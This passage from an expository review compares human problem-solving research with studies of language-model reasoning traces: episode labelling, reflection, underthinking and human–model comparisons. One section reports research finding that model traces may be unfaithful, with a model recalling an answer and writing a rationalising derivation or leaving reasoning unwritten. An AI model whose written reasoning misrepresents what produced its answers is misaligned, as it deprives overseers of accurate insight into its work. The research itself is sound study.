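| Skip the column | 22 |
| Stop working on the problem | 2 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 262 |
| Write 0, because taking 8 from 2 leaves nothing | 202 |

Researchers have seen pupils make all four kinds of error. In this account, a pupil switches briefly from running a procedure to solving a problem, then returns to the procedure. Her problem solving is very limited. She looks for something she can do in the current column and doesn't consider what will follow or check whether 262 + 283 comes to 425.

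The theory predicts some bugs that no pupil would ever have, and these are hard to exclude. Brown and VanLehn added a rule that pupils reject repairs that leave a gap in the middle of an answer. The rule excluded one absurd bug, but it also excluded the real bug in the first row of the table.

Pupils are also less consistent than a faulty computer program. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, reports that some bugs replace others within a short time, as the theory had predicted. A pupil who still can't borrow might skip the column in one problem and reverse the digits in another. People seem to follow the steps they know quite faithfully but vary more in how they make repairs. This makes bugs harder to identify from a fixed list. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, built software that instead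 infers from a student's answers how she has combined basic skills incorrectly.

### Giving a procedure the right problem

A correct procedure gives a wrong answer if a person sets up the problem incorrectly. John Clement, Jack Lochhead and Elliot Soloway asked college students to write an equation for the statement that there are six times as many students as professors, using S and P for the two numbers. The correct equation is S = 6P, and 63% of the students found it. On three similar problems, the success rate was about 30%. Most who failed wrote the equation backwards, as in 6S = P. But the students solved more than 95% of a set of ordinary algebra exercises, so they knew how to work with equations once they had them.

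Some students seemed to replace the words of the sentence with symbols from left to right. Others pictured six students and one professor and wrote down what they saw. Writing a program may discourage both habits, because the program has to calculate one number from the other. In a test Schoenfeld describes, only nine of 17 professional engineers wrote a correct equation for a problem of this kind. The next day, all 17 wrote a correct program for a similar one. Nobody had discussed the first problem with them, although some may have thought about it overnight.

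### Procedures for finding subgoals

Some procedures create the subproblems. One is means–ends analysis, which both people and the General Problem Solver use to reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. If a person can't yet take the action that would reduce the difference, making that action possible becomes a subgoal, and she applies the same procedure to it.

In Newell and Simon's example, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance. His car can reduce it, but the car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one, so he telephones them. He worked through the obstacles one at a time until he reached a problem he could solve with a phone call.

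The method works less well when a solution requires a move that seems to lead away from the goal. In one puzzle, three hobbits and three orcs must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and orcs must never outnumber hobbits on either bank. Halfway through, one hobbit and one orc have to go back together. Studies in the 1970s found that people had particular trouble at this point, as one would expect if they were trying to get more travellers across with every trip.

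To work backwards, a solver starts from the goal and asks what would have to be true to reach it. Players of the Game of 24 do this when they have a 4 and look for a 6 to multiply it by. *Learning to think mathematically* includes a geometry problem that suits the method well. Two lines cross, and a point P is marked on one of them. The task is to construct, with a ruler and compass, a circle that is tangent to both lines and touches the marked line at P.

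Suppose the circle is already drawn. A line that touches a circle is perpendicular to the radius at that point, so the centre must lie on the perpendicular to the first line at P. The centre is also equally far from both lines, so it lies on the line that bisects the angle between them. It is therefore where the perpendicular and the bisector meet. The remaining steps are to draw the perpendicular and bisect the angle, and students learn fixed procedures for both.

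Means–ends analysis and working backwards are less precisely defined than long multiplication. The person still has to decide which difference matters or which property of the circle to use, and neither method guarantees a solution.

### When advice is too general to follow

The mathematician George Pólya collected advice of this kind, such as examining special cases, in *How to Solve It* (1945). Mathematicians recognised their own habits in the book, but in experiments up to the 1970s, students who learned its strategies generally improved little. Schoenfeld thinks that Pólya's descriptions help people recognise a strategy but lack the detail needed to use it.

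Consider the problem of finding a formula for this sum, where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1:

1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n + 1)!

The special cases to try here are n = 1, 2 and 3, which give 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24. These fall short of 1 by 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24, which suggests that the sum is always 1 − 1/(n + 1)!. To prove this, we assume the formula holds for some n, so the gap is 1/(n + 1)!, or (n + 2)/(n + 2)!. Adding the next term, (n + 1)/(n + 2)!, reduces the gap to 1/(n + 2)!, as the formula requires.

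Another of Schoenfeld's problems asks how the roots of a polynomial change when its coefficients are put in reverse order. Trying n = 1, 2 and 3 could waste a lot of time here, because the useful special cases are polynomials that are easy to factor. Schoenfeld therefore replaces Pólya's advice with narrower rules. One is to try n = 1, 2, 3 in order and look for a pattern when a problem depends on a whole number n. Another is to try polynomials that factor easily when a problem concerns the roots of polynomials. Pólya's single piece of advice probably contains a dozen more such rules, and according to *Learning to think mathematically*, students can learn to use them.

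But a student with dozens of narrow rules has to know which one to use. Schoenfeld tested how much this matters in a calculus class, where students learn fewer than a dozen important integration techniques. Half the class received a method for choosing among the techniques, and the rest studied as usual. The first group did significantly better on a test, although they spent less time studying (an average of 7.1 hours, compared with 8.8) and had no extra training in the techniques.

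### Do people reason by rules of logic?

Some psychologists think people also have procedures for logic, even if they have never studied it. Suppose a hand of cards contains a king or an ace, or both, and there is no king. Almost anyone can see that there must be an ace. In the "mental logic" theories of Lance Rips and Martin Braine, people reach this conclusion by applying a rule that lets them infer q from "p or q" and "not p". The rule depends only on the form of the sentences, so it works whatever they are about.

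Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models has no such rule. A person imagines the possibilities (a king alone, an ace alone, or both), discards those with a king, and sees that the only one left has an ace.

Many findings fit both the rule theories and Johnson-Laird's theory. For example, Evans found that, given "if there is a B, there is a 3", people reason less easily from "not 3" to "not B" than from B to 3. In the rule theories, the harder inference takes several steps because people have no single rule for it. In Johnson-Laird's theory, people at first imagine only the case with a B and a 3, and have to think of the others. Braine and colleagues found in 1984 that they could use the rules an argument required to predict how difficult people would rate it, but arguments that require more rules often involve more possibilities too.

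The predictions differ when people have to keep track of what is false. Suppose that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

The hand can't contain an ace, because an ace would make both of the first two statements true. But when Yevgeniya Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird asked people whether it could, nearly everyone said yes. Johnson-Laird had predicted such errors from the idea that people imagine what would make each statement true and neglect that the other statements must then be false. People did much better on control problems, where this neglect doesn't lead to a wrong answer.

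This result is hard to explain with mental logic. People who apply only valid rules may fail to reach a conclusion, but there is no obvious reason why nearly all of them should reach the same wrong one. A defender of mental logic could reply that people misunderstood the unusual instruction that exactly one statement is true, and so applied valid rules to the wrong premises. Still, Johnson-Laird's theory has the advantage that it predicted which problems would mislead people.

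People may reason differently from one another, and the same person may reason differently from one time to the next. In 2002 Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst, Yingrui Yang and Johnson-Laird recorded people thinking aloud about problems with several premises. Some drew diagrams of the possibilities, while others worked from one "if" sentence to the next. The children Siegler studied also used several methods to add, so it may be a mistake to look for a single method in either case.

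### Logic and the brain's language network

People encounter most logical problems in words, so they might also solve them with the brain areas that process language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), a team led by Evelina Fedorenko, tested this with brain scans. Because language areas lie close to areas with other functions, the team first located each volunteer's language network by finding where the brain responded more to sentences than to lists of invented words.

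In one task, volunteers worked out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]. In a second, they judged easy and hard arguments of the kind Evans studied. In a third, they picked the odd one out among geometric patterns. If people reason with language, the language network should respond more strongly when the reasoning is harder. The network's response to sentences exceeded its response to invented words by 1.55 percent signal change, the usual measure in such scans. Its response was only 0.26 higher when volunteers had to find a rule than when they applied one, and the differences between hard and easy arguments and between hard and easy patterns were too small to be reliable.

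These comparisons can't rule out that language contributes equally to easy and hard problems. The network responded strongly to both kinds of argument, presumably because people had to read them. So the team also tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Both performed at or near chance on grammar tests, yet one found the rule for 19 of 25 number lists and the other for 39 of 40. On pattern problems, they scored well above average for their age. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating logic and language*, they could also communicate the rules with gestures or a sketch.

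This is strong evidence that some adults can reason without much language, but it is weaker evidence about deduction from sentences, because the patients could not take that test. Earlier studies also found that arithmetic and algebra don't engage the language network in scans and that some people with aphasia can still do them. However, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) maintain in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* that language is critically involved in conscious thinking.

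Kean and colleagues' results weaken the argument that AI systems should reason in text because people think in sentences. Such systems might still be able to reason, because a language model need not divide its work as a brain does, and its text can include equations and code. The study also concerned adults, so it leaves open whether children need language to learn logic. People can write down their reasoning even if they don't think in words, and Kean and colleagues suggest that words, digits and diagrams help because people can use them to store partial results. A reasoning trace might likewise help a model by storing results, whatever form the computation takes inside it.

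### Paper, diagrams and calculators

Most schoolchildren can multiply 637 by 829 on paper. To multiply 637 by 9, a child works out 9 × 7 = 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, then works out 9 × 3 + 6 = 33, and so on until she has 5,733. She writes the other two subtotals underneath and adds all three. The steps are the same as in mental multiplication, but she only has to remember one small product and one carried digit at a time. She also has a record that she or a teacher can check.

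Diagrams can reduce searching as well as the load on memory. Jill Larkin and Simon argued in 1987 that a good diagram puts facts that people need together in the same place, while a written description may put them several sentences apart. In 1993 Malcolm Bauer and Johnson-Laird found that the kind of diagram matters when people solve problems with two "or" statements. A diagram with arbitrary symbols for "or" didn't help, but people drew many more correct conclusions from one where they imagined inserting pieces to complete a path, because it made the alternatives easier to see.

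A calculator carries out the whole procedure, so the person using it only has to choose the calculation and judge the result. People may fail to judge the result. In 2019 Mark LaCour and colleagues gave college students an on-screen calculator that secretly added 15% to some answers. Very few students became suspicious. Those who were better with numbers were more likely to notice, although they used the calculator as much as the others.

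## Do language models already move between modes when they reason?

Researchers have divided reasoning traces into episodes, as Schoenfeld did with his students' speech. They found that reasoning models move between analysing, exploring, calculating and checking far more than models that answer directly do. It is less clear how much these moves help. Models often check an answer without changing it, and they sometimes drop an approach that would have worked.

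### Labelling traces sentence by sentence

In the earliest study of this kind, *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 3,087 sentences that DeepSeek-R1 had written on 38 problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. They used Schoenfeld's six episodes and *monitor*, which covers remarks such as "But wait, hold on." Some sentences seemed to need two labels, for instance when the model was planning how to check an answer, so the team also labelled whole paragraphs as general work, exploring or verifying. When R1 moved to a different episode, it tended to go from planning to implementing, and from reading or exploring to analysing.

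Several of the same researchers then built an automatic version called ThinkARM. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, gave 100 olympiad-level problems to 15 models and used GPT-5 to label all 410,991 sentences in the responses. They added an eighth label, *answer*, for sentences that state the final result. To test the labels, people labeled 7,067 sentences from nine of the problems, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 86.33% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

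GPT-5 agreed with people on 91% of the sentences they had labelled *explore* but on only 72% of those they had labelled *monitor*. It labelled 16% of their *analyse* sentences as *implement*. In the professor's transcript, too, it was hard to tell thinking about a problem from starting to calculate.

Li and colleagues divided each trace into 25 equal parts and looked at where each kind of sentence fell. Reading comes almost entirely at the start. Analysis, planning and exploring are also most common early, but they decline gradually. Implementing peaks in the middle, and verifying increases steadily towards the end. Monitoring is most common at the beginning and the end.

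These curves show when each activity happens but not how much of the text it takes up. They are also averages over many traces, and a smooth average could hide a model that keeps going back and forth between activities. Siegler found a similar problem with average solution times, which hid the variety of ways children add.

### One model with thinking on and off

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in size and training as well as in how they answer, so the cleanest comparison is within a single model. Qwen3-32B is a hybrid thinking model, which can write a reasoning trace first or answer directly. The table shows how it divided its tokens among the eight episodes on the olympiad problems.

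| Episode | Share, thinking on | Share, thinking off | Tokens, thinking on | Tokens, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2.88% | 6.87% | 372 | 182 |
| Analyse | 25.58% | 13.03% | 3,308 | 345 |
| Plan | 7.79% | 6.82% | 1,007 | 181 |
| Implement | 36.86% | 65.76% | 4,767 | 1,742 |
| Explore | 11.56% | 0.97% | 1,495 | 26 |
| Verify | 10.54% | 3.42% | 1,363 | 91 |
| Monitor | 1.76% | 0.30% | 227 | 8 |
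| Answer | 3.04% | 2.82% | 393 | 75 |

With thinking off, the model spent about two-thirds of its tokens on implementing and almost none on exploring. With thinking on, it spent nearly three times as many tokens on implementing, but their share of the total fell to 36.86%. It also spent 15 times as many tokens on checking and more than 50 times as many on exploring. The share spent on planning hardly changed.

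The other models followed the same pattern. Those with open reasoning traces spent 9% to 14% of their tokens exploring, while the highest figure for an ordinary model was 2.58%, for GPT-4o. For OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, only the final answers were available, and those looked much like the answers of ordinary models. A user who sees only the answer therefore can't tell how much exploring came before it.

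A model can have a mix of episodes like R1's without having R1's ability. Developers had trained several small models on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters compared with R1's 671 billion, divided its tokens among the episodes in much the same way as R1.

Li and colleagues also tested four of the models on 50 grade-school word problems. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B spent 55.89% of its tokens verifying and 16.48% implementing. With thinking off, it did no verifying. R1 spent only 8.19% of its tokens verifying, so such heavy checking is not typical of reasoning models. Still, waste like this is one reason developers want models that can skip the reasoning trace.

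### Which moves go with correct answers?

Li and colleagues wrote each response as a string of episode labels and looked for short sequences that distinguish reasoning traces from ordinary responses. The most distinctive were exploring followed by monitoring, and the reverse. For example, a model might suggest a pattern, remark that the algebra is getting messy, and suggest another. Ordinary responses mostly went straight on towards implementing. However, the measure only records whether a sequence occurs in a response, and a long response has more chances to contain any given sequence, so some of the difference must come from length alone.

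They then took 500 traces from five open reasoning models and fitted a regression to predict which ones ended in a correct answer. The predictors were the length of the trace, the share of tokens in each episode, and the number of moves from each episode to each other one. Moves from exploring to monitoring (coefficient +0.41) or to analysing (+0.31) predicted correct answers. A high share of tokens in exploring (−0.54) predicted wrong answers, as did moves from exploring directly to verifying (−0.45) or to the final answer (−0.41).

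Each coefficient is the change in the log odds of a correct answer when a feature increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. A coefficient of +0.41 multiplies the odds by e^0.41, or about 1.5. For a trace that would otherwise have a 50% chance of being correct, one standard deviation more of exploring followed by monitoring is associated with a 60% chance, and one standard deviation more of exploring overall is associated with a 37% chance.

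Li and colleagues suggest that exploring helps when the model then monitors its progress or returns to analysis, and hurts when the model keeps exploring or checks a half-formed idea. That is plausible, but these are only correlations. The regression did not control for problem difficulty or for which model wrote the trace. Hard problems probably make a model both explore more and fail more often, so exploring could correlate with wrong answers without causing them. And with more than 70 features and only 500 traces, another sample could give quite different coefficients. To test whether monitoring after exploring helps, researchers would have to make a model do it more often and see whether it solves more problems.

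### What shorter traces leave out

Long traces take a lot of compute, so developers have trained models to write shorter ones. Li and colleagues compared three such methods, all applied to the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. L1 rewards the model for keeping to a length the user sets. ThinkPrune continues reinforcement learning with a token limit. A method by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette trains the model to use fewer tokens on problems that need less work.

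| Version of the model | Tokens per response | Analyse | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,897 | 26.93% | 11.43% |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 28.32% | 9.94% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 20.75% | 8.37% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 18.34% | 6.99% |

L1 cut the tokens spent on verifying from 1,131 to 170. It mostly removed loops in which the model analysed, verified and analysed again, or verified, analysed and verified again. ThinkPrune removed fewer of these loops, and Arora and Zanette's method kept most of them. The shortest traces lost the most loops, as one would expect from length alone, but length doesn't explain why verifying also became a smaller share of what was left.

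A reasoning trace can be shortened without changing its mix of episodes. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a newer method that shortens traces by training the model's confidence in its answers. When its developers labelled the shorter traces with ThinkARM's eight episodes, the shares of implementing, exploring and verifying were nearly the same as before.

### Does checking change the answer?

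Losing some checks matters only if they were correcting mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted everything in a trace after the model's first possible answer as reflection. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections did not change the answer. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

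The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because many reflections followed an answer that was already right. The effect on accuracy is more informative. Depending on the model, reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it wrote 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. That is a quarter more errors, so someone who badly needs the right answer might prefer to let the model keep reflecting. However, the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is not a very sensible use of the extra tokens.

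Reflection seems to help more in training than in use. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on traces cut off at the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on traces with six answers than on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. It made no difference whether the traces contained corrected mistakes or only confirmed right answers. Kang and colleagues suspect that long traces help because they show several ways of solving the same problem.

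Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. R1-Zero's accuracy was rising when it began to write "wait" more often during training, but these results suggest that reconsidering answers more often may explain little of the improvement.

A model can also revise before it has stated any answer, for example by correcting a slip halfway through a calculation. Kang and colleagues count this as part of the first try. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a trace. They trained small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) with R1's training algorithm and tested them on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They then used GPT-4o to search more than a million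 of the models' traces, and it found changes of strategy in about 6.31%. Those traces were usually less accurate than the rest, and the changes did not become more common as training went on.

Making the models reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro took the fifth of the problems on which a model had been least certain, measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens, and asked it those problems again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose by 8.41 points. Some of this gain may come from having a second attempt. But even when the models were uncertain, their own changes of strategy did not reliably help, so these small models seem to have been poor at choosing when to reconsider.

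*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also concludes that people have overrated models' ability to correct themselves. It reports that when the first step of a trace is wrong, the final answer is usually wrong too. A hard problem could cause both errors, so this doesn't prove that the first error caused the second. A more telling result is that the models wrote about as much after a first step that was already enough for the right answer as after a wrong one. They apparently couldn't detect when more reasoning was needed.

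### Giving up a good idea

Models can also switch too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They split the traces of R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, at each change of approach, which the model often marked with a word such as "alternatively". On a 2024 American mathematics competition, traces that ended in a wrong answer had 418% more of these changes and 225% more tokens than traces that ended in a right one.

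In one case, QwQ wrote that two equations in a problem looked like those of ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11). Setting the two expressions equal would have been a good way to continue. The model dropped this idea after 411 tokens, tried 24 others and guessed an answer after 7,681 tokens. Wang and colleagues score such a trace by the share of tokens that come after the first promising idea, which here is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A wrong answer with no promising idea scores 0, because there was no such idea to abandon.

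Two other models, given the correct answer, judged whether each idea was promising. In over 70% of the wrong responses, at least one of them judged with confidence that some idea could have led to the solution. This is weaker evidence of underthinking than it seems, because in a test the judges accepted about 18% of wrong ideas. If they made such mistakes independently, a response with ten hopeless ideas would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.818¹⁰) of seeming to contain a good one. Their mistakes are probably not independent, since ideas in the same response tend to be alike, but the 70% figure could still be much too high.

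Preventing the switches is a better test. A model computes the probability of each possible next token from a score, and Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of words like "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each new idea. This divides the odds of choosing such a word by e³, or about 20, so a 40% chance would drop to about 3%.

QwQ's accuracy on the competition rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so hasty switching seems to have hurt this weaker model. R1's accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, even though the number of switching words in its responses fell by more than half, from 13.8 to 5.7. A prompt telling R1 to complete every idea did not help, as its accuracy with that prompt was 72.4%.

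Later work still diagnoses underthinking but doesn't treat all switching as a fault. *SmartSwitch* (2025) finds underthinking more often on harder problems and in wrong answers, and notes that a model has to be able to leave an approach that isn't working. Schoenfeld's students failed because they never abandoned approaches that weren't working. *SteadyThought* (2026) still describes frequent switching as a fault of reasoning models. It trains the model at the points where it might leave a promising idea, so that it learns to prefer continuing there without losing the ability to switch elsewhere.

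### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

So far we have assumed that traces show how a model reasons. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace can be valid (its steps are sound) without being faithful (it reflects what the model relied on). A model might recognise a problem from its training, recall the answer and then write a valid derivation. Wason and Evans thought that people did something similar in the card task.

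*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) argues that models often rationalise in this way. Its experiments varied whether the prompt contained the final answer, and the models' performance depended much more on seeing the answer than on the reasoning that came with it. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary traces, because a model that relies on an answer in its prompt may still have to work one out when the prompt doesn't include it.

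Another approach is to test whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks such as grade-school mathematics and judging whether a text is positive or negative. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, between 74% and 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on a set of medical questions. R1 also depended on its steps, but when Grok-4 judged whether texts were positive or negative, it depended on its steps less with its reasoning mode on than off.

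A low figure doesn't show that the written steps are false. A model that can do an easy sum without writing anything down will reach the same answer if someone removes a step. The written steps are more useful to a model on harder problems.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied which sentences of a reasoning trace most affect the final answer. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. At every sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it, and 100 times from just before it, so that it could write a different sentence. From the second set, they kept only the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original. They counted a sentence as important if the final answers in the two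 sets differed a lot.

The most important sentences were those that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work, including those where the model backtracked. Sentences that carried out calculations were the most common but mattered much less.

An older method gives the opposite result. If researchers interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately, the sentences containing calculations change its answer most. Both results make sense because a calculation brings the model closer to an answer, but once the model has chosen a plan, it usually does the same calculation however often it starts again.

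One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so five of them suggest 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three, and the answer is 19. The model first headed for 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell over sentences 6 to 12. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and the chance jumped.

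The conversion gave 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore has 19 binary digits. The model flagged the discrepancy with 20, checked its arithmetic, and eventually traced the discrepancy to a leading zero it had counted. The change of approach and the later check both worked. If the researchers had interrupted the model right after sentence 13, they would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

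Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens to compute the next one. Some parts of the model concentrated their attention on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that planned, expressed doubt or checked something. Disabling these parts reduced accuracy more than disabling other parts at random. But a sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets, which makes this result harder to interpret.

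The main results come from 20 traces by one model, on problems it solved only some of the time, where the choice of plan can most affect the result. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used attention to find influential sentences in the traces of a smaller model distilled from R1. Many of these sentences were again about planning or reflection.

These experiments are good evidence that a written plan can affect the answer, since replacing the plan changes what the model does next. They don't show why the model chose that plan, and the reasons for the choice may not appear in the text. The unwritten part of the reasoning may be growing. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, go through a similar mix of episodes, but *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) found that Astra writes down less of its work and branches less. If a short trace contains no check after a calculation, a researcher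 can't tell whether the model skipped the check or did it without writing it down.

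## How do models' reasoning moves differ from people's, and does teaching them human moves help?

Reasoning models plan, calculate and check, as people do, but perhaps at different points and for different reasons. To compare them, researchers have begun to give people and models the same problems. Both spend more effort on many of the same problems, but they seem to differ in when they monitor their own work. Experiments with small models suggest that the effect of teaching a model human habits depends on which habits it already has.

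### The same problems take longer

Effort is the simplest thing to compare. In 2025 Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They timed people's answers, but for models they counted the tokens in the reasoning traces rather than timing them, because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they used seven types of problem, and within each type, problems that took people longer also led to longer traces. Arithmetic required the least effort from both people and models, and the ARC challenge, in which a solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another, required the most. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that de Varda's team first found the pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and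 then in five other open models.

The result is interesting because nobody designed the models to match people in this way. But we can infer little about method from it, because different methods can produce the same pattern. For example, a child who counts from one and a child who counts up from the larger number will both take longer over 9 + 8 than over 2 + 1.

Dujmović and Vankov's group doubted that brains and models follow similar algorithms, and Hu questioned whether the length of a reasoning trace measures effort at all. De Varda replied that the match between models' token counts and human effort needs explaining, whether or not the traces are faithful. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) finds that giving a model a larger or smaller reasoning budget does not change how close this match is, but it also calls token counts a coarse measure. People and models may also differ in when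 they stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) distinguishes recognizing that a problem is difficult from deciding how long to work on it, and contrasts people, who disengage, with models, which keep working.

### What people and models do with the effort

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025; a different Li from the one behind ThinkARM) looked at what the traces contain in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They used cognitive science research to list 28 elements of reasoning in four groups.

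| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Consistency, building complex ideas from simple ones |
| Monitoring and control | 5 | Judging one's own ability, managing goals, evaluating progress |
| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | By sequence, hierarchy, cause or position in space |
| Operations | 12 | Verifying a step, backtracking, picking out relevant facts, reasoning forwards or backwards |

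GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element as absent, partly present or present. The main collection has 192,212 traces, mostly from 16 text models. For the comparison with people, the team wrote 30 problems that need no expertise and collected 1,346 transcripts of volunteers thinking aloud about them. Fifteen of the text models each produced one trace for each of these problems, 450 in total.

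Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, found that models used a wide range of elements on well-structured problems, which have clear goals and known methods. But on ill-structured problems, such as dilemmas, they fell back on reasoning forwards one step at a time, even though successful traces organised the material in more varied ways.

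The 2026 revision makes this look less like a fault peculiar to models. People's transcripts contained 41% fewer elements on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, while models' traces contained only 26% fewer. The link with success remains. Li and colleagues measure it by how much more often an element and a correct answer occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log [P(element and success) / (P(element) × P(success))]

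The measure is 0 if the two are unrelated, and the team also counts negative values as 0. Averaged over all the elements, it was 0.217 for ill-structured problems and 0.091 for well-structured ones. Some of this difference may come from counting negative values as 0, which means chance variation can only raise the average. The effect would be larger for ill-structured problems, because there were far fewer of them.

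People and models differ more clearly in how they monitor their reasoning. When problems were ill-structured rather than well-structured, people paid more attention to their goals and their own limits, and checked their work about as much. Models did less of all three. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work from training on problems with verifiable answers, so they check less when an answer can't be recomputed. That would also explain why Qwen3-32B checked its answers to grade-school problems so heavily.

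People's transcripts also gave clearer signs of failure. Consistency was 77% more common in their correct transcripts than in their incorrect ones. The gap was less than a quarter as large for models, so a model's wrong trace usually reads as smoothly as a right one. People spent 25% of their reasoning on monitoring and control when they got the answer wrong, compared with 17% when they got it right, partly because they said things like "I am not good at this type of problems". Models checked individual steps 71% less when they got the answer wrong than when they got it right.

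Models also tended to start solving too soon. On problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, 45% of their traces began with reasoning forwards from the given facts. The sequence most associated with success began with picking out which facts mattered, and Schoenfeld's professor also made sense of the problem first.

### Comparing speech with text

The human sample is large for think-aloud research, with about 45 recordings per problem. But there were only ten problems of each type, and all ten ill-structured ones were case analyses, so the study offers limited evidence about ill-structured problems in general. The models tested were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, far weaker than the systems that now solve famous problems in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite one such result, OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up.

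People's speech and models' written traces are also different kinds of record. A person can think without speaking, and what she says is at most a by-product of her thinking, whereas a model's trace feeds into the computation of every later token. This difference could easily affect how often people and models seem to check their work, since a person may check a sum silently.

Length also complicates the comparison. Longer traces have more room for every element, so the team divided each score by the logarithm of the trace's length. On one question, about a friend who is slow to answer texts, a participant spoke 285 words and the model Olmo-3-7B wrote 744, or 2.6 times as many. If we count length in words, the adjustment lowers the model's scores by only about 15% relative to the person's.

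Comparing how each group changes between types of problem avoids some of these difficulties, because people's transcripts are all speech and models' traces are all text. The finding about monitoring is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison of overall levels. Even so, the topic of a problem may affect the labels. The participant whose friend was slow to text back said that it hurt because "timely texting is important to me", and GPT-4.1 labelled this as self-awareness. The team defines self-awareness as assessing one's own knowledge and abilities, but this remark is about feelings, and it concerns a friendship, which a model doesn't have.

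### Giving a model an outline

Li and colleagues tested whether better structure improves answers. For each type of problem, they found the sequence of elements associated with success and turned it into instructions. For a dilemma, they instructed the model to identify the conflicting values, think of possible resolutions and then trace the consequences of each. The model received the whole outline before it began, whereas Chain of Mindset, a system described later, chooses a kind of thinking at each step.

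The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 on dilemmas. The five weakest lost 3.6 points on average across all problems, and two models with 1.5 billion parameters lost 9.5 and 13.1. Li and colleagues think that following a plan while solving a problem is too much for a weak model. People learning a new procedure have a similar difficulty.

Ability doesn't explain all the results. Olmo-3-7B, one of the weakest five, gained 6.7 points. Another of the five, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems but lost 22.7 on well-structured ones, so the outlines seem to have disrupted methods that already worked. The results for single models are also noisy. They come in steps of 2 points, which suggests 50 problems of each type. With that many problems, an accuracy of around 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

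The gains on dilemmas are also hard to interpret, because dilemmas have no answer key. GPT-4.1 instead judged each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a response that sets out the conflict, the options and their consequences may look more like Claude's without being wiser. The experiment did not exactly teach models to reason like people, because the outlines came from successful model traces. Outlines taken from people would probably have been similar, since people's and models' successful sequences on the 30 shared problems had five of their seven elements in common.

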